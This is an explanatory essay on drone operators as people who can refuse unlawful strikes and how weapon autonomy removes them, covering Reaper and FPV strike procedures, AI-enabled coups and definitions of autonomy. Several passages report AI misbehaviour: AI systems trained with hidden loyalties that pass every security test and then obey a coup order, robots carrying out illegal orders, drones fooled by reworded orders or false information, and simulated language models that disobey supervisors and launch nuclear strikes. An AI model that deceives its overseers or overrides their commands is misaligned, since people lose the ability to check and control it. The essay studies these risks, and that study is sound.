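# Remote operators of armed drones and uncrewed vehicles as people who can refuse, and the pressures replacing them with autonomy

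## How remotely operated weapons work and who takes part in a strike

A remotely operated weapon is an armed aircraft, ground vehicle or boat with nobody on board. A person somewhere else watches through its cameras, steers it and fires its weapons over a data link. This is called teleoperation. The crew of a large American drone may sit in Nevada while the aircraft circles over the Middle East, but the pilot of a small attack drone in Ukraine is often within ten kilometres of it.

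Three countries had armed drones in 2010, and more than 40 had them by 2024, according to Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*. The study, written for the Australian Army's research centre, draws on interviews with 38 Ukrainians and Australians, including soldiers, officials and drone makers. In the war in Ukraine, Ukrainian forces used up roughly 10,000 drones a month in 2024 and more than 200,000 a month in 2025.

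### The two links

Every remotely operated weapon depends on two streams of data. One carries commands to the vehicle, such as turn, climb, point the camera or fire. The other returns video and telemetry (the vehicle's readings of its own speed, height and condition). An FPV ("first-person view") drone is a small, cheap attack drone that a pilot flies through its forward camera. It uses a radio receiver for the commands and a separate video transmitter for the picture.

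One stream can fail while the other works. U.S. Air Force investigators described the crash of an MQ-1 Predator, a large armed drone, whose crew lost usable video and telemetry during a descent. Because the aircraft still responded to every command, it never switched to its stored emergency flight plan, and the crew kept steering by instrument readings they could no longer trust.

Solid obstacles block radio between two ground-level antennas, so operators at long range relay both streams through a satellite or a second drone hovering in between. Some FPV drones trail a hair-thin optical fibre back to the pilot instead of using radio. Molloy puts their usual range at 15 to 25 kilometres in January 2026, and ranges of 40 to 50 have been reported since. The spool is heavy and the fibre catches on trees.

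Jamming means transmitting noise on the frequencies a link uses, so that the receiver cannot pick out the real signal. Signal delay, or latency, is the time between an event in front of the camera and its appearance on the operator's screen, plus the time a command takes to travel back. Loss of link means that commands or video stop getting through, whether because of jamming, a broken part or a hill. A large drone that loses its link can fly a route its crew loaded in advance, while a cheap FPV drone drops or continues in the same direction.

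### One strike by a Reaper

The MQ-9 Reaper is the Predator's larger successor. It has a wingspan of 20 metres and can carry up to eight laser-guided Hellfire missiles. The U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper* fact sheet lists a basic crew of two. The pilot, an officer, flies the aircraft and commands the mission, while an enlisted sensor operator runs the cameras and guides the weapons. They sit in a ground control station, which serves as their cockpit.

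A mission intelligence coordinator works alongside the crew. Clausen's *Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial CAP capabilities* describes this person as the go-between for the crew and the troops they are supporting, who also watches for changes in terrain, weather and threats. A separate group of image analysts follows the same live video from another site. Clausen also describes a launch crew near the war zone, which launches the aircraft by line-of-sight radio and then hands it to the crew in the United States by satellite. That arrangement is changing. Air Combat Command's *MQ-9 Reaper* (2026) describes the crew in the United States controlling the entire mission over long-distance links.

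American doctrine divides an unplanned strike into six stages: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The definitions of these stages come from the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*. The information about who takes part comes mostly from Thompson's *Cleared hot*, which describes how Reaper and Predator crews at one American wing carry out attacks. Thompson and Clausen both wrote for that wing's public affairs office, so they describe the procedure as it is supposed to work.

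Suppose a Reaper is supporting soldiers on the ground. The crew notices some men who may be hostile (find). It must then positively identify the men and locate them precisely enough to attack (fix). A Reaper can do both almost at once, because the aircraft that spots the target also carries the weapon. The sensor operator keeps the camera on the men (track). If the crew loses sight of them, it may have to identify them again.

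The target stage is often the longest, and it involves the most people. The pilot contacts a joint terminal attack controller (JTAC), who directs air attacks on behalf of the troops on the ground. The JTAC takes the matter to the ground force commander. A targeting specialist estimates the likely damage to people and property nearby. A judge advocate, or military lawyer, checks the strike against the law of armed conflict, including the rule of proportionality, which requires that the expected harm to civilians not be excessive compared with the military gain. If the commander is satisfied, he asks the first one-star general above him for approval. Thompson's officers said the whole process, from identification to strike, takes between a few minutes and several hours.

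The attack comes next (engage). The JTAC reads the pilot a standard set of attack instructions, the "nine-line", and the pilot briefs the sensor operator on how the weapon will go in. After they work through their checklists, the JTAC gives clearance, the pilot squeezes the trigger, and the sensor operator holds a laser on the target for the missile to follow. Peter Lee, a British academic who sat beside a Reaper crew during one strike, told Fighter Sweep that the man on the screen had about 30 seconds left once the missile was in the air. Afterwards the crew keeps the cameras on the spot to see what the missile did and whether a second attack is needed (assess), so they are among the first to see the result.

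Most of the people in this chain can halt a strike. The general and the ground commander can withhold approval, and the pilot can decline to fire. The lawyer advises the commander, who decides whether to follow the advice. The JTAC can call an abort before launch, and the crew then holds fire and waits for a new clearance. If the weapon is laser-guided, the JTAC can also order an abort after launch. The sensor operator then moves the laser to empty ground, and the missile follows it. This doesn't work with the satellite-guided bombs that the Reaper also carries. The intelligence coordinator controls neither the aircraft nor the missile, but can raise a doubt.

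Lee's *Rights, Wrongs and Drones* recounts how a doubt was enough to stop a Royal Air Force Reaper strike. The crew had legal clearance to attack a confirmed Taliban target, who was standing well away from anyone else. Just before weapon release, the sensor operator thought he glimpsed a second person at the edge of the picture. The pilot had seen nothing and reminded the others that they were cleared to fire. The intelligence coordinator was unsure. They talked it over, and the pilot agreed to call off the attack and wait for another chance.

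For a planned strike, staff at an air operations centre nominate and vet the targets, usually three or four days ahead, and put them into a daily order. Once commanders approve that order, the authority to engage normally passes to whoever operates the weapon. In an unplanned strike, the operator may need clearance from somebody outside the aircraft, as in the sequence above. Thompson's officers said that most of their wing's strikes were unplanned.

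### One strike by an FPV drone

An FPV strike has the same broad stages but involves far fewer people. The best first-hand description is *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* by Jakub Jajcay (2025), a former Slovak officer who spent six months in 2024 and 2025 as a volunteer on a Ukrainian FPV team in the Donbas. The team's drones had four propellers, measured seven to twelve inches along each side, and carried up to 1.5 kilograms of explosive. Each drone could be used only once because the pilot flew it into the target, where it exploded.

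The pilot wears goggles that show the view from the drone's camera. A navigator sits nearby with a wider view, including video from reconnaissance drones following the target. Another person fits the explosive. Names for this job vary between units, but Ukraine's K-2 unit calls it "spotter" and trains people for it from scratch in two weeks, according to Euromaidan Press' *New “spotter” specialists join Ukraine’s drone combat teams after two-week training* (2025). The basic team in Kyiv Post's *World’s Best Combat Drone Pilots* consists of a pilot, a spotter and a technician. RSI Europe, a company that supplies FPV equipment, describes the navigator as the real leader of the team because the navigator talks to the command post, receives the target and gives the pilot directions to it.

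A reconnaissance drone finds the target and higher command asks for a sortie. The team may refuse, as Jajcay's team did when weather, technical trouble or radio interference made a hit impossible. Otherwise they prepare a drone, and about a quarter of the time they find a fault that grounds it, most often in the command receiver or the video transmitter. They may also wait up to half an hour for a free radio frequency, because a dozen teams can share a handful of frequencies.

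Once the drone is airborne, the navigator tells the pilot where to fly. Jajcay's drones had no compass or satellite navigation, so the pilot relied on knowing the ground and on the navigator's directions. RSI Europe says the pilot may never see the target directly and has to trust the navigator. As the drone descends in the last seconds, trees and buildings come between it and the pilot, and the link starts to fail. Pilots sometimes deal with this by climbing, pointing the drone at the target and letting momentum carry it there. The explosion destroys the drone's camera, so the crew needs another drone overhead to see the result. When everything went well, a strike took about 15 minutes from request to impact.

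Jajcay calculates that 43 percent of sorties hit the intended target and exploded properly. The share falls to between 20 and 30 percent if the requests that the team declined are included. These figures come from one team, whose drones used simple analogue radios. Molloy's interviewees describe a later shift to digital video links that hop between frequencies and are harder to interfere with.

Jajcay mentions no lawyer and no damage estimate between the request and the launch. A higher headquarters may have made checks that a team at the front would not see. Within the team, the person who fits the explosive can hold up the strike only before takeoff. The navigator can call the pilot off during the flight. The pilot strikes by steering the drone into the target, with no separate trigger, and can turn it away for as long as the link lasts.

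The operators also face very different levels of danger. Nobody on the battlefield can shoot at a Reaper crew in Nevada. Watling (2025), *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, reports from visits to Ukrainian units that FPV pilots have to stay still while they fly and that Russian forces hunt for them.

### Ground robots and boats

An armed ground robot is a small wheeled or tracked vehicle, typically with a machine gun on top, that an operator drives and fires while watching through its camera. Ukrainian forces use uncrewed ground vehicles mainly to haul supplies. Watling found that some assault units also move armed ones up to the flank of an attack, where their fire makes enemy soldiers take cover while the infantry closes in. A gun crew in the open there would be easy to hit. Unlike an FPV drone, the robot can fire many times and come back. Its control link is harder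 to maintain, because the obstacles that interfere with a drone's link in its last few metres of flight surround a ground vehicle for the whole trip.

Attack boats work more like FPV drones. The usual Ukrainian type is a low, fast boat packed with explosives, which a distant operator steers into the side of a ship using a camera and a satellite link. RUSI's *One Operator, Many Platforms*, a guest commentary by Richard Drake for the British defence institute, credits such boats, together with deception and persistence, with forcing Russia's Black Sea fleet to disperse, although Ukraine has almost no conventional navy.

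### The people behind an uncrewed weapon

"Uncrewed" means only that no one is aboard the vehicle. The Reaper strike above needed a pilot, a sensor operator, an intelligence coordinator, a JTAC, a ground commander, a targeting specialist, a lawyer and a general, as well as image analysts. Mechanics, armourers, communications technicians and software engineers keep the system running. A Reaper patrol can continue around the clock for months, with one aircraft replacing another, so each flying job needs several shifts of people.

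Drake estimates that older large drones need as many as 150 to 200 people per aircraft, counting maintenance, piloting and targeting crews. The figure comes from an article arguing that one operator should control many drones, but its order of magnitude is consistent with the range of jobs involved.

Small drones need far fewer people each. An FPV team has about three. *Two targets and ammo with one drone* (Euromaidan Press) describes a strike drone that reaches 50 to 150 kilometres behind the front and has a crew of four, made up of a pilot, a navigator, a technician and a sapper (explosives specialist). But each FPV drone needs a pilot's full attention throughout its flight, so an army that uses 200,000 drones a month needs a great many pilots. Ukraine is short of soldiers of every kind. Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, reports frontline units at 50 to 60 percent of their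 authorised strength, and stretches of five to ten kilometres held by at most twelve fighters, with drones and ground robots covering much of the rest.

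## What a refusal point is, and the argument that remote operators are one

A refusal point is a person whose own action is necessary for a strike and who could refuse to take it. FPV and Reaper pilots meet the first condition. Military lawyers and intelligence coordinators do not, because a strike can go ahead over their objections.

The general who approves a Reaper strike is a harder case, because military rules require the approval but the crew can launch the missile without it. This matters mainly when the order is illegal, since whoever gives it may also skip the approvals but still needs the people at the controls.

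Operators can withhold a strike only if they control the weapon, know roughly what they are shooting at, have time to object, and can refuse without risking a punishment such as execution. If a commander can hand the controls to another crew within minutes, one refusal only delays the strike unless the next crew refuses too.

### Error-catching, accountability and abort buttons

Refusing is different from catching an error, though people often confuse the two. The Royal Air Force sensor operator whose doubt stopped a Reaper strike shared the crew's aim of hitting the target and nobody else. The most famous case is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel on duty in September 1983 when the early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Procedure required him to notify the leadership. He instead declared a false alarm, correctly, because the satellites had registered sunlight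 reflected off clouds as missiles. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, call this an act of disobedience and ask whether military AI could allow for it. Petrov did break procedure, but nothing in their account suggests that he would have kept quiet about a real attack.

One way to tell the two apart is to ask what the operator would do if the machine's information were perfect. An operator who was only guarding against mistakes would fire, while one who objects to the order would still refuse. Better sensors could therefore have made Petrov's judgment unnecessary, but they wouldn't remove an operator's reason to refuse an order to fire on a crowd of protesters.

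Accountability comes after the strike. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further action by an operator. It might keep a fuller record than a human crew does, and a court could use that record to convict the commander who launched it. The prospect of a trial may deter some commanders, but it gives nobody the chance to stop the strike. If the strike was part of a successful seizure of power, the people who ordered it will also be the ones appointing prosecutors.

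A weapon with an abort button still has no refusal point if the supervisor has only two seconds to press it, will go to prison for pressing it, or is the same person who gave the order.

### The argument in five steps

The case for seeing remote operators as a safeguard can be set out like this:

1. Using force on a large scale has always needed the cooperation of many people.
2. Where armed forces rely on teleoperated weapons, the operators are among those people.
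3. Some operators would refuse a grossly unlawful order, or an order that serves a seizure of power.
4. Their refusal would make the order harder to carry out.
5. Weapons that select and engage targets on their own remove the need for these operators.

If all five hold, replacing teleoperation with autonomy removes an obstacle to massacres and coups, even if the autonomous weapons perform better than people in ordinary combat and hit fewer civilians by mistake.

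The first and last steps of the argument are old. In *On Violence*, the political theorist Hannah Arendt argued that even a totalitarian ruler depends on secret police and informers (reproduced in the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics*, 2013). She thought only robot soldiers could change this, by letting one man with a button destroy whomever he pleased. In *Reflections on Violence*, Arendt (1969) cited a forecast that such soldiers would make human ones obsolete "within a very few years". More than half a century later they haven't, so newer forecasts deserve some caution.

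Human Rights Watch (2012) warned that autonomous weapons would feel no compassion for their victims and that autocrats could turn them on their own people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how societies might lose control to AI bit by bit, describes two ways security forces restrain a government. They can refuse particular orders. They can also overthrow the government, or stand aside while others do, so it has to avoid antagonising them or doing too much harm to the people they come from.

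### From automated armies to coups

The most detailed version of the argument is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. The paper is about AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and robots that can fully replace a soldier. These technologies would be far more capable than the drones now flying in Ukraine.

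The authors note that anyone staging a coup today has to win over soldiers, who often refuse. Robots that replace soldiers would remove this difficulty. The authors expect military rivalry to push states to automate quickly, perhaps without adequate safeguards, and somebody then has to decide whose orders the machines will follow. In one of their scenarios, a head of state insists during a crisis that the new robots obey the commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which takes priority. The robots end up carrying out some illegal orders.

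Davidson went further in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview on the AI risk podcast AXRP. He thought the US Constitution was clearly meant to limit a president's control of the military, but he was not confident that its text rules out a robot army loyal only to the president.

That kind of loyalty is open, and opponents can fight it. The paper also warns of hidden loyalty, where an AI system appears to serve an institution but really works for somebody else. Suppose the head of an AI company replaces the engineers with AI systems that answer only to him, and tells them to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of systems. That generation builds it into the one after, and eventually some of these systems control military robots. The officers who buy the robots don't know whom the robots serve, and the robots pass every security test before taking part in a coup.

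The engineers who build AI systems are a check much like soldiers, because as long as the work needs them, they can refuse to do it or tell somebody about it. According to an April 2025 paper, inserting a hidden loyalty into a prominent AI system unnoticed would still be very difficult, because it took a lot of technical work and the deception that developers could train into a system was crude and easy to discover. The paper predicted that automating AI research would make it much easier.

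A plotter might also hack an army's autonomous weapons, or use AI to design and build new ones without human workers who might expose the plan. Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 percent, but called the number "very made up".

### One order, two fleets

Suppose a president who has lost an election refuses to leave office, and a crowd surrounds his palace. He orders a hundred armed drones overhead to fire on the crowd, which is plainly unlawful. The drones could be controlled by remote operators or by software, with the same aircraft, cameras and weapons in either case.

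In the first version, every drone has its own crew. The order passes down through several commanders to a hundred pilots, each of whom can see the crowd on a screen and may recognise the street. Some fire, some refuse outright, and others report a fault in the link or ask for the order in writing. The president learns how many will obey only as it happens, and by then several hundred people know what he ordered.

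In the second version, the drones select and engage targets themselves. The order is now a boundary on a map and a description of what counts as a target, and one officer with the right access can enter both. Mechanics fuelled and armed the aircraft that morning, but they believed it was for a routine patrol. The officer can still refuse, but the president would then need to find only one replacement.

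*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which a military drifts from human to AI control of its drones. Human operators at first command the fleets remotely. AI then becomes so much better than they are at directing large groups that it takes over nearly all the control, and political leaders write their rules for defence and escalation directly into the drones.

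### How well the premises hold up

The history of coups is evidence against the premise that large-scale force needs many people. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, some of which needed only a few battalions. On AXRP, Davidson explained this with a theory from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* that soldiers want above all to avoid killing one another, so they side with whoever they expect to win. Plotters therefore capture the radio station and announce that they have already won, or they call the senior officers together, declare that everyone present has agreed, and wait to see whether anybody objects. Davidson thinks 10 percent of the forces could be enough if the other 90 percent did nothing. The premise therefore has to be weakened to say that large-scale force needs active help from some people and inaction from a great many more.

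Whether a plotter needs drone operators depends on the army. Drones can't arrest a minister or hold a radio station, and a ruler with plenty of loyal infantry could do without drone operators. The operators matter more where drones do much of the fighting, as they do along the thinly held Ukrainian front.

Remote operators might not refuse, since soldiers often obey criminal orders. American troops killed several hundred unarmed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam in 1968, though a few refused to shoot. Singh's theory gives another reason for doubt. If soldiers mostly watch one another when deciding whether to obey, hardly anyone will refuse on some days and nearly everyone will on others. Some seizures of power also never involve an obviously criminal order. Davidson gives the example of Venezuela, where elected leaders removed the checks on their power over many years. A drone crew ordered to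 keep a camera on a demonstration may see no reason to refuse.

Still, the argument needs only some operators to refuse, and the person giving the order can't easily tell which ones would. Today's plotters have to work out who would support them, and every person they approach might report them. The owner of software could instead test the same order in simulation a thousand times to see whether it complies before giving the order for real. Forethought similarly argues that a coup would be much less risky for someone who could reliably tell which AI systems would go along with it.

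A bigger gap in the evidence is that most of it comes from wars against foreign enemies, and very little concerns drone crews ordered to fire on their own citizens. International debate has done little to fill this gap because, as Human Rights Watch points out, states have discussed autonomous weapons mainly in terms of the law of war. Orders to attack people at home would probably meet more resistance. Davidson describes American military personnel as very much opposed to breaking the law, and mentions the friction that arose when President Trump wanted their help in deterring protests. But that evidence is about the military in general, and drone crews working far from the scene may behave differently from soldiers who are there.

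Refusal can also hinder lawful defence. A crew that can refuse to fire on a crowd can also refuse to fire on an invading column, out of fear, exhaustion or sympathy with the invader. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, lists soldiers' fatigue alongside their empathy and their ability to refuse as natural brakes on conflict, but fatigue slows a defender as much as an aggressor. Inaction can even help a coup, because crews who stay out of it when the government orders them to stop the plotters become part of Davidson's passive 90 percent.

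One reply is that most crews will support the defence of their country, so if one declines, another will usually take over, whereas crew after crew is likely to refuse an order to massacre civilians. This assumes that soldiers mostly judge well, which they might not in a deeply divided army. The other reply draws on Singh. If a coup succeeds because everyone believes that everyone else has accepted it, a crew that refuses openly holds back one missile and also shows the others that the matter isn't settled.

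The last premise, that autonomy removes the need for operators, is true of some weapons and not of others. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, discuss Ukrainian drones whose "last mile" autonomy lets them finish an attack after jamming has cut the link. A pilot who chose the target before the link failed could have refused to do so. The premise applies in full to weapons that are given only a broad goal and plan the attack themselves. People still have to maintain, arm and launch these weapons, but they may not know what the target will be. Wood and colleagues also expect that the human directing a group of autonomous aircraft may come to be seen as a bottleneck as combat speeds up.

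A machine could also refuse, if its software were built to reject certain orders. The Forethought paper recommends that military AI reject orders that break the law. Such a machine might even be more dependable than a soldier. It would not fear ending up on the losing side, so capturing the radio station would not sway it, and all hundred drones above the palace would hold their fire.

But all hundred drones would be running the same software. If the president's staff found a wording of the order that got past one drone, it would get past the rest. They could also feed the drones false information, for instance that the crowd was an armed invasion force. The Forethought paper predicts that AI systems will have less context than people and be easier to fool. Whoever controls the software might also delete the rule. Drones with a hidden loyalty would refuse unlawful orders in every test and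 then obey a real one.

A machine can also disobey by using force when ordered not to. Fujimoto and Benz describe simulations by Xu and colleagues in which language models disobeyed their supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes.

Machines that always followed the law would create a different problem. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, pointed out to Davidson that the United States began with an illegal break from Britain, and that it may be healthy to keep such breaks possible. Davidson conceded that building today's law into an automated army could lock in too much. Nobody can settle in advance which side human crews will take in a constitutional crisis, but Davidson added that automating an army does settle which side it will take, whether or not anyone intends this, so there is no neutral option.

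## Remote control, partial autonomy and full autonomy: where the last human decision falls

Journalists and officials use "autonomous" both for a drone that finishes an attack on a target its pilot chose and for a drone that searches for targets on its own. The pilot of the first drone could have refused to attack that target, while the person who launched the second may not have known what it would hit. The opportunity to refuse a strike therefore depends on when a person last made a decision about it and what that person decided.

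### The Pentagon's definitions

Much of the debate takes its vocabulary from the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a policy directive that the White House ordered the Pentagon to update in June 2026. The directive calls a weapon autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further input from an operator after someone switches it on. Selecting means identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for attack.

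An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that selects and engages targets by itself, but its operators can stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable.

A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A specific target group is something like one particular formation of enemy tanks, while tanks in general, or all tanks of one model, would be too broad. The weapon's software may find possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank them, time the shot and steer the weapon through the last part of its flight (terminal guidance), as long as the operator keeps control of the decision about what to attack.

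The directive does not apply to munitions that an operator guides by hand, and it gives laser-guided and wire-guided ones as examples. A Hellfire missile that follows a Reaper crew's laser therefore falls outside it, and an FPV drone controlled through an optical fibre probably does too.

Academics more often speak of a human "in the loop" or "on the loop". *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an article on the law and policy site Just Security, matches these terms to the Pentagon's. A human in the loop roughly corresponds to a semi-autonomous weapon, which attacks only what a person has picked. A human on the loop is closest to an operator-supervised weapon, where a person watches and can intervene.

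Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that the phrase "human in the loop" misleads and that the Pentagon should drop it. The phrase suggests that somebody watches over a weapon until it hits, which was never true of many ordinary weapons. Horowitz worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive on autonomous weapons, and he points out that it never mentions a human in the loop. It requires that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In one of his examples, a pilot fires a future missile that then switches on its own seeker, looks for an enemy aircraft and dives at whatever its software identifies. Nobody can recall the missile, but a commander still authorised the attack and a pilot still launched it, as with today's radar-guided missiles.

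Horowitz is right about that, but "appropriate human judgment" is no better a guide to who can refuse. It works for assigning responsibility, since a court can hold the commander to account for a decision made hours before the strike. Refusing requires more, because people can only refuse what they know about. A commander who sends out an aircraft to destroy any enemy bombers it meets and a pilot who watches one truck for ten minutes before firing have both exercised judgment, but the pilot knows far more about what will happen.

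### Time and specificity

A more useful measure for this purpose has two parts. The first is the time from the last human decision to the impact, where the last human decision is the latest moment at which a person can still approve or stop that particular strike. The second is how specific that decision was, which we can roughly measure by counting the different things the weapon could hit while still doing what the person chose. The count is one for a pilot steering at one truck, ten for an operator who selects a formation of ten tanks, and unknown for someone who sends a drone to attack any vehicle in a valley.

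The time between the last human decision and the strike is, on its own, a misleading measure of the chance to refuse. A cruise missile can fly for an hour after launch, but somebody chose the building it will hit and could have refused. People have the least chance to make an informed refusal when they must decide long before the strike and without knowing specifically what will be hit.

The table runs roughly from the latest and most specific decisions to the earliest and vaguest.

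| Weapon | What a person last decided | When |
|---|---|---|
| FPV drone on an optical fibre | To hit this person or vehicle | Up to impact |
| FPV drone on a radio link | To hit this person or vehicle | Until the link fails, often in the last seconds |
| Drone that locks on to a marked target | To hit the object the operator marked | At the marking, or later if the link holds |
| Switchblade 600, an American drone that dives into its target (earlier versions) | To hit a selected target | Usually at the final dive |
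| Altius, an American attack drone | To attack a target the drone has found | When the operator approves the attack |
| Quadcopters in Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb | To hit a target group on the operator's screen | At the selection, if the link then failed |
| Russian Molniya drone with an onboard computer | Reportedly, to attack a site such as a petrol station | Before launch |
| Harpy, an Israeli drone that hunts radars | To attack radars that are transmitting | At launch |
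| Kargu-2, a Turkish quadcopter, in Libya | Disputed | Disputed |
| V2U, a Russian attack drone | Reportedly, to send it out to find targets | At launch |
| Ten Ukrainian quadcopters, 2024 | To attack everything in an area | Before the drones cut their link |

### From the pilot's hand to the radar hunter

A drone's radio link often fails in the last seconds of its dive, and the pilot then can't turn it away if someone comes near the target. A fibre-optic cable lets the pilot turn the drone away at any point before it explodes.

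Lock-on software takes over at about the same stage. The operator marks a target, and the drone follows it by comparing successive camera images. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, describes this as the only machine vision application in large-scale use in the war in Ukraine by August 2026. The operator still chooses the target, but may be unable to change their mind if jamming cuts the link.

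Operators may use less autonomy than a weapon offers, as they did with earlier versions of the Switchblade 600. According to Just Security, those versions could pursue a selected target after losing their data link, but operators mostly flew them by hand and gave up control only for the final dive.

The gap between capability and practice is wider for the Altius. Its maker, Anduril, markets it as having an operator "on the loop", which would make it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. The drones can recognise and track targets and coordinate an attack among themselves. But in a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive said that when an Altius finds a possible target, the operator has to decide whether it attacks or aborts, which would make it semi-autonomous in use.

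In June 2025, Ukraine used drones to attack airfields deep inside Russia in Operation Spiderweb. According to Just Security, operators selected the final target groups on their screens. The drones also carried software that could correct their flight after the signal dropped and identify and rank targets. If an operator selected a row of parked aircraft and then lost the link, the software might have chosen which aircraft to hit, so the operator would have decided on the group but not the individual target. The difference hardly matters for parked aircraft, since the operator would presumably have been content with any of them.

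In the early 1990s, Harpy could already detect a radar's transmissions, fly to the source and destroy it. Nobody picks the particular radar, so Just Security considers Harpy arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. Whoever launches it does at least know what kind of target it will attack, and radars can be identified by their transmissions. Horowitz similarly says that software can more plausibly be shown to recognise enemy ships and planes accurately than to judge whether a particular person is a combatant.

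The Kargu-2 is the most disputed case. A 2021 report to the United Nations Security Council described its use in Libya's civil war against supply convoys and retreating fighters, with no data connection between operator and drone. Some analysts concluded that it had been fully autonomous. STM, the manufacturer, disputes this and says a human operator carries out the drone's precision strikes. The missing data link doesn't prove full autonomy, because a drone that locked on to a target its operator had marked could also finish the attack without one.

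Russia began using the V2U drone in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence described it as autonomous, and it can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for CSIS, a Washington research institute, is inconsistent about whether fully autonomous weapons are already in use. It says at one point that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy and that Russia has come closest with the V2U, but later says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

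Part of the confusion may come from their demanding standard for "true" autonomy, under which a weapon is given only a goal, then plans its own route, navigates without satellites, finds the target and chooses how to strike it. The Pentagon's definition requires only that the weapon can select and engage targets on its own, so a drone could follow a route that a person programmed and still count as an autonomous weapon.

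### Ten quadcopters near Chasiv Yar

The clearest reported case of people giving up the decision altogether became public on 10 June 2026, in Matthew Sparkes's New Scientist article *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). Its source, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, heads the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center. At a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, he described a single test from two years earlier. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), by the researcher Gerald Mako, places the test around mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar, a heavily contested town west of Bakhmut.

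Ten quadcopters flew to the front line and switched to what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode", in which they searched an area and attacked whatever they found. They had no link to anyone. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes him as saying that nobody could see any video and that "everything it sees will be killed". The people who launched the drones could have refused, but after launch they could neither stop an attack nor find out what the drones were attacking.

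Nobody watched the deaths either. Ukrainian crews later flew piloted drones over the area and found what Kokhanovskyy described as "a couple of soldiers, one truck". The sector was heavily fought over, so something else might have killed the soldiers. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026), which summarises a report by the technology site Ars Technica, adds that it is unclear how well the drones chose targets compared with human pilots. The story rests on the word of one man who makes drones, though Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) calls it a confirmation by a manufacturer. Mako notes that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it.

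Officially, Ukraine does not field weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement, but accounts of the exact rule differ. Mako describes a ban on using AI in the final stage of an attack, which would seem to forbid the lock-on software that Ukrainian units use routinely. Tom's Hardware describes a ban on fully autonomous final-stage targeting of people, which fits practice better. Officials at a press event said the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies.

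One academic quoted by New Scientist concluded that the test must have shown keeping people in the loop works better militarily. Later events make that doubtful. Meduza reported that Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said in July 2026 that Ukraine was testing drones in Crimea that select their own targets. Meduza knew of no deaths from those attacks.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

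Russia's Molniya drones have left more physical evidence. On 6 July 2026, one of these small winged drones hit a wall on its way to attack a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, and the debris killed three civilians, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026). Ukrainian investigators believe that an operator programmed the drone to fly to the station and that its software would then have chosen a target there, such as a propane tank.

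The investigators base this on wreckage from several Molniya drones. The drones had cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas to receive an operator's signals. One computer was unencrypted, so experts could read the stored terrain images and the code, which they say showed what the drone had been trained to attack. New York Times reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, but the wreckage of the one that killed the civilians does not appear in their article. Bondar told the newspaper that the Nvidia chips were the best evidence of Russian experiments with AI. Nvidia replied that its chips have many uses.

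The missing antennas are good evidence that nobody was steering, but they reveal little about who chose the target, because a drone flying to fixed coordinates wouldn't need an antenna either. The code is more useful for answering that question, and what the public knows of it comes from Ukrainian experts.

If the investigators are right, a person chose the petrol station, although news reports called this drone fully autonomous. Whether the software also selected a target depends on whether we count the station or the tank inside it as the target. The operator's decision was more specific than that of someone launching a Harpy, who doesn't know which radar it will hit. The operator could have refused to attack a place where civilians buy fuel. But once the drone was flying, no one could call it off, whoever was at the station.

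### A formation that scatters

Just Security describes a case in which a reconnaissance aircraft spots a formation of enemy tanks, and 20 minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones to destroy it. Under the Pentagon's definitions, the swarm is semi-autonomous because a person selected the formation as a specific target group. But by the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have split up to seek cover, and the definitions don't make clear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one.

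A tank moving at 30 kilometres an hour covers ten kilometres in 20 minutes. By the time the swarm takes off, the tank could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres around the place where the aircraft saw it, and the circle keeps growing during the flight. Two minutes after the sighting, the circle would have been only about three square kilometres. A decision to attack anything that can move therefore becomes less specific as the sighting ages. Unless a sensor has tracked each tank continuously, the software can recognise a tank of the right model but can't tell whether it belonged to the original formation. The order to destroy that formation has then become an order to destroy any tank of that model in the area, and the U.S. Department of Defense expressly does not count such tanks as a specific target group.

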